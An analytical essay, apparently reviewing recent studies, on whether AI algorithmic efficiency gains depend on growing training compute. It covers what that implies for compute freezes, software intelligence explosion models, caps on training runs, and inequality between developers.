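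Forethought compares two totals for efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025, both from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025). Along the compute frontier, which reaches 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, a little below the frontier trend's value for 2017, the same innovations raise efficiency only 155-fold, so an LSTM would need 1.55 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match what the newest methods achieve with 10¹⁸. These totals correspond to efficiency doubling about every 7 months along the frontier and every 13 months at the fixed budget.

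The doubling times differ less between versions of the study than the totals do. The fits in the current version imply totals of roughly 9,000× along the frontier and 160× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which still correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. The first version's text also gives 20× for 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the current version gives 20× for 10¹⁶ FLOP, which agrees better with the fits.

Almost all of the 155× gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer in 2017, which contributed about 60×, or six of the seven doublings. Mixture of experts and smaller refinements contributed the remaining factor of 2.6, or one doubling every 70 months over eight years. The 13-month doubling time therefore averages one large jump with a long period of slow progress.

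Progress at a fixed amount of training compute looks faster when it includes better training data, which the 155× figure leaves out. Although Patel and Han's experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP began after the move to transformers, efficiency still doubled every 18 months with new recipes and data, compared with every 38 months with new recipes alone.

These differences matter a great deal to anyone forecasting a freeze in compute. The table shows what five years at each past rate would add:

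| Past rate | Yearly gain | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute frontier, 2017–2025 | 3.5× | 510× |
| Fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, including the move to transformers | 1.9× | 23× |
| Fixed 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025, including better data | 1.57× | 9.5× |
| Fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, without the move to transformers | 1.13× | 1.8× |

A forecaster who assumes compute stops growing but keeps the frontier rate of algorithmic progress is using the first row, even though much of that rate came from compute growth.

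### The argument for a slowdown

If past efficiency gains needed growing compute, and future gains resemble past ones, then gains would be slower under fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, and think that limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Growing compute could have contributed to past gains in two ways. It made existing improvements more valuable, as when the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale. It may also have helped researchers find improvements, because an idea that does little in a small run is easy to overlook. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of training on human feedback, which would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

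The evidence for the first premise is mostly about pretraining loss and relies on a long extrapolation. Ho also pointed out that AI has recently improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that some important gains don't need larger runs.

The second premise is weaker. The 155× figure measures how well today's methods work in a small run, but researchers found those methods while training compute was growing. If it had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they might have missed some of them, or found others that nobody has looked for.

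### Improvements that more compute makes available

Forethought describes two ways to think about where improvements come from. In one, researchers draw from a single pool of possible improvements, each of which saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. More compute lets them run more experiments, but it doesn't change what is in the pool. An idea that would cut the compute needed by a factor of three today would still do so if someone found it two years later.

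In the other, each level of compute has its own pool of improvements, which become available when training runs are large enough for them to matter. Researchers gradually exhaust the pool as more of them can afford to work at that scale. An idea that gives a 3× gain today might give a 100× gain later. Larger runs would also make good ideas easier to recognise, since a larger gain stands out more clearly against a well-tuned older method.

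The second picture lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, which is a reason to expect less of it in future. But it also makes the past a worse guide, because the pool of possible improvements at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP may be very different from the pool at 10¹⁸. Forethought therefore thinks that accepting scale dependence could either raise or lower a forecast of progress during a compute freeze. It leans towards the view that larger scales have more room for improvement, partly because the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things that other primate brains can't.

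That comparison shows that scale can bring new abilities, but it is weak evidence of how many algorithmic improvements become available as scale increases. The argument also depends on when the freeze starts. Researchers might have years of unexplored ideas to work through at the new scale if the freeze followed a rapid increase in compute, but the easy ideas would probably be gone if it followed a long period at the same scale.

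### Algorithms for a world of growing compute

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how a lack of training compute could stop progress. The usual assumption is that capability C is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T:

C = A · T

They contrast this with a deliberately extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

The two formulas agree as long as A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. This 10-fold increase in compute raises capability 100-fold because it also lets the earlier algorithmic improvements take effect.

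When A is above T, measured efficiency (C/T) equals T, so it grows with compute alone, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM does.

Real algorithms don't have such a sharp cut-off. Gundlach and colleagues' fits suggest that the transformer is already about 60 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so finding it would have helped a developer who could never do a larger run. Their result depends on small training runs, so Cunningham and colleagues overstate it when they write that it shows "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong.

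They also suggest that the scale dependence may have arisen because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so developed algorithms that work best at large scale. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than anyone would ever have, and could not have tested them. Under a lasting limit on compute, the incentives would change, and researchers might find algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of invention responds to what is scarce or plentiful.

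Cunningham and colleagues suggest this possibility but do not test it. They point to academic laboratories, which already work this way to some extent. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't show how much better a small model could become with methods designed only for small models, because they tested components that became standard in modern models, many of which large developers use. Their finding that refinements to the transformer since 2017 have brought only small gains in small models therefore doesn't rule this possibility out, even though academics have had little compute for years.

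### Whether better data would avoid the limit

A developer could also improve its training data without making its runs larger. Ho thinks the training-compute limit may apply less to progress from data, and raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments alone could be enough for rapid progress. Each environment is a set of tasks with a way to check or score the model's attempts. Cunningham and colleagues consider pretraining filters a one-time boost, but think developers might be able to keep expanding their post-training data, and that AI systems could help build it.

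Patel and Han's results support the idea, since newer data alone gave a 12× gain at a fixed 10¹⁹ FLOP. But data improvements can also depend on scale. Ho cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. If reinforcement learning environments work the same way, a model trained under a compute limit would gain less from them than a larger one. Some better data also comes from stronger models, and under a freeze the most capable developer might have no stronger model to learn from.

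Ho names two other ways around the limit. Researchers could find improvements that make the scaling curve much steeper and are already valuable at current budgets, or they could find many scale-invariant improvements. He suspects both are hard, because otherwise people would probably have found them already. This is reasonable evidence that they are hard for human researchers, but weaker evidence that they would be hard for a much larger workforce of capable AI systems.

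### AI systems that improve themselves

Scale dependence matters most to the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make ever faster progress on the same hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a software feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI without more physical inputs. It adds that the loop is not guaranteed to sustain itself.

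The same paper projects a roughly 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over a decade. It assumes that compute grows 10,000-fold and that efficiency and compute keep growing in their present ratio, so efficiency rises about 5.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The projection does not explain why the two are linked. If compute growth caused the efficiency gains, a freeze in compute would end them, whereas the software feedback loop requires them to continue.

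Many models of the loop depend on the return to research. If doubling all the research done so far doubles algorithmic efficiency, the return is 1. In the simplest models, progress accelerates if the return is higher and fades if it is lower. Ho thinks earlier estimates of the return were biased downward because they assumed efficiency gains of 3× a year, whereas his best guess is now about 10×. He thinks they were also biased upward because they attributed gains from larger training runs to research. He is unsure of the net effect, but considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question.

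The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough idea of the second effect. They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both grow by a factor of 3 a year in their estimate, so the return is 1. Under their other assumptions, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model ability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

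If algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.9× a year, the rate at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same calculation gives a return of about 0.57. One extra point would then have to raise productivity by about 27%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect has been at most about 9% since early 2025. They base this on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported, which is probably too high. They also think the effect is growing, so a higher threshold would make a self-sustaining loop harder to reach but wouldn't rule it out.

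The 27% is only an illustration, because the calibration assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on capability, and scale dependence undermines that assumption too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that better algorithms could add much more capability when the fixed compute budget is larger. A rate measured at 10¹⁸ FLOP may therefore be too low for a feedback loop that begins at 10²⁷ FLOP.

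A separate objection concerns the compute that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it can't, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues describe the empirical results as inconclusive. A shortage of compute for experiments would limit how quickly researchers find improvements, whereas scale dependence limits how much an improvement helps a training run of a given size. Scale dependence could therefore still limit a developer that can run unlimited small experiments.

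Training runs could also grow while a developer's total compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. A developer in that position could shift compute away from experiments and increase the total used for final runs up to tenfold. It could do this only once, and it would have less compute left for finding new algorithms.

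METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested AI research directly at small scale by asking AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers declined much more slowly, and each 1% speed-up cost an estimated $2,500 or so. This suggests that current agents quickly use up the easy improvements at a fixed scale. But the agents' result comes from a single run on one task, and better agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

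### Caps on training runs

Some policy proposals would limit the size of training runs to slow the development of dangerous AI. Such a cap becomes less effective over time as better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap would be equivalent to a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The proposal would therefore also ban some algorithmic research, though it acknowledges that such a ban would normally be a bad idea.

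Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on growing compute, the estimate of 3× a year is too high for a world with a cap. The cap would then last longer, and there would be less need to restrict research. At 1.9× a year, for example, a run at the cap would be equivalent to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years, about a tenth of the figure at 3× a year. However, no one has measured the fixed-compute rate at 10²⁴ FLOP, and it could be higher or lower than 1.9×.

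Cunningham and colleagues' argument about incentives counts against Forethought's conclusion. A cap would give every developer near it a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well with less compute than the cap allows, so progress from the years of growing compute could understate how fast better algorithms would erode the cap. Their extreme model also raises the concern that, if researchers kept finding algorithms that needed more compute than the cap allowed, anyone who later broke or lifted it could make a sudden large advance.

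Catching up with existing models is a more immediate problem. The proposed cap is one hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Forethought gives for current training runs, so developers could train smaller models on the outputs of stronger ones that already exist. MIRI's median estimate for this kind of catch-up was 16× a year. Scale dependence in pretraining gives little reason to expect that rate to fall, at least until capped models approach the level of today's best. A cap would probably do more to hold back capabilities that no model has yet reached.

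Forethought is more confident about the opposite policy, which would let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic research. Under a proposal it describes, AI 2040, the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Over that increase, an improvement that scaled like the move from LSTMs to transformers would become about 90 times more valuable. Even a badly implemented version would be obviously better than the older method, so researchers would need less skill to notice it.

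This is a good argument about improvements as important as the transformer. It applies much less to improvements like the model-growth technique, which a million-fold increase in compute would make less than twice as valuable. A restriction on research could more plausibly delay discoveries like that.

### Gains for large and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues argue that large developers have benefited more from algorithmic progress than small ones. Their current estimate of 3,360× total progress applies only at the 2023 frontier. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress is 20×, which is less than the 32× that the first version of their paper gives for Moore's law over ten years. They conclude that new architectures could increase inequality between developers.

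The widening gap looks larger in compute-equivalent figures than in loss. Suppose one developer trains with 10¹⁸ FLOP and another with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. According to the published fits, the small developer's reducible loss is 1.9 times the large one's if both use LSTMs, and 2.3 times if both switch to the Retro Transformer. The switch lowers both developers' reducible loss, but the large developer's falls by a larger proportion.

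Other improvements may favour small developers. Strict data filtering seems to help most at small budgets, and training on a stronger model's outputs helps developers who are behind. The claim about inequality is therefore best supported for architectures.

If the compute used in training runs were capped, the largest developers would stop gaining from scale once they reached the cap. Smaller developers could keep increasing their compute until they reached it too, and existing scale-dependent algorithms would become more valuable to them as they did.
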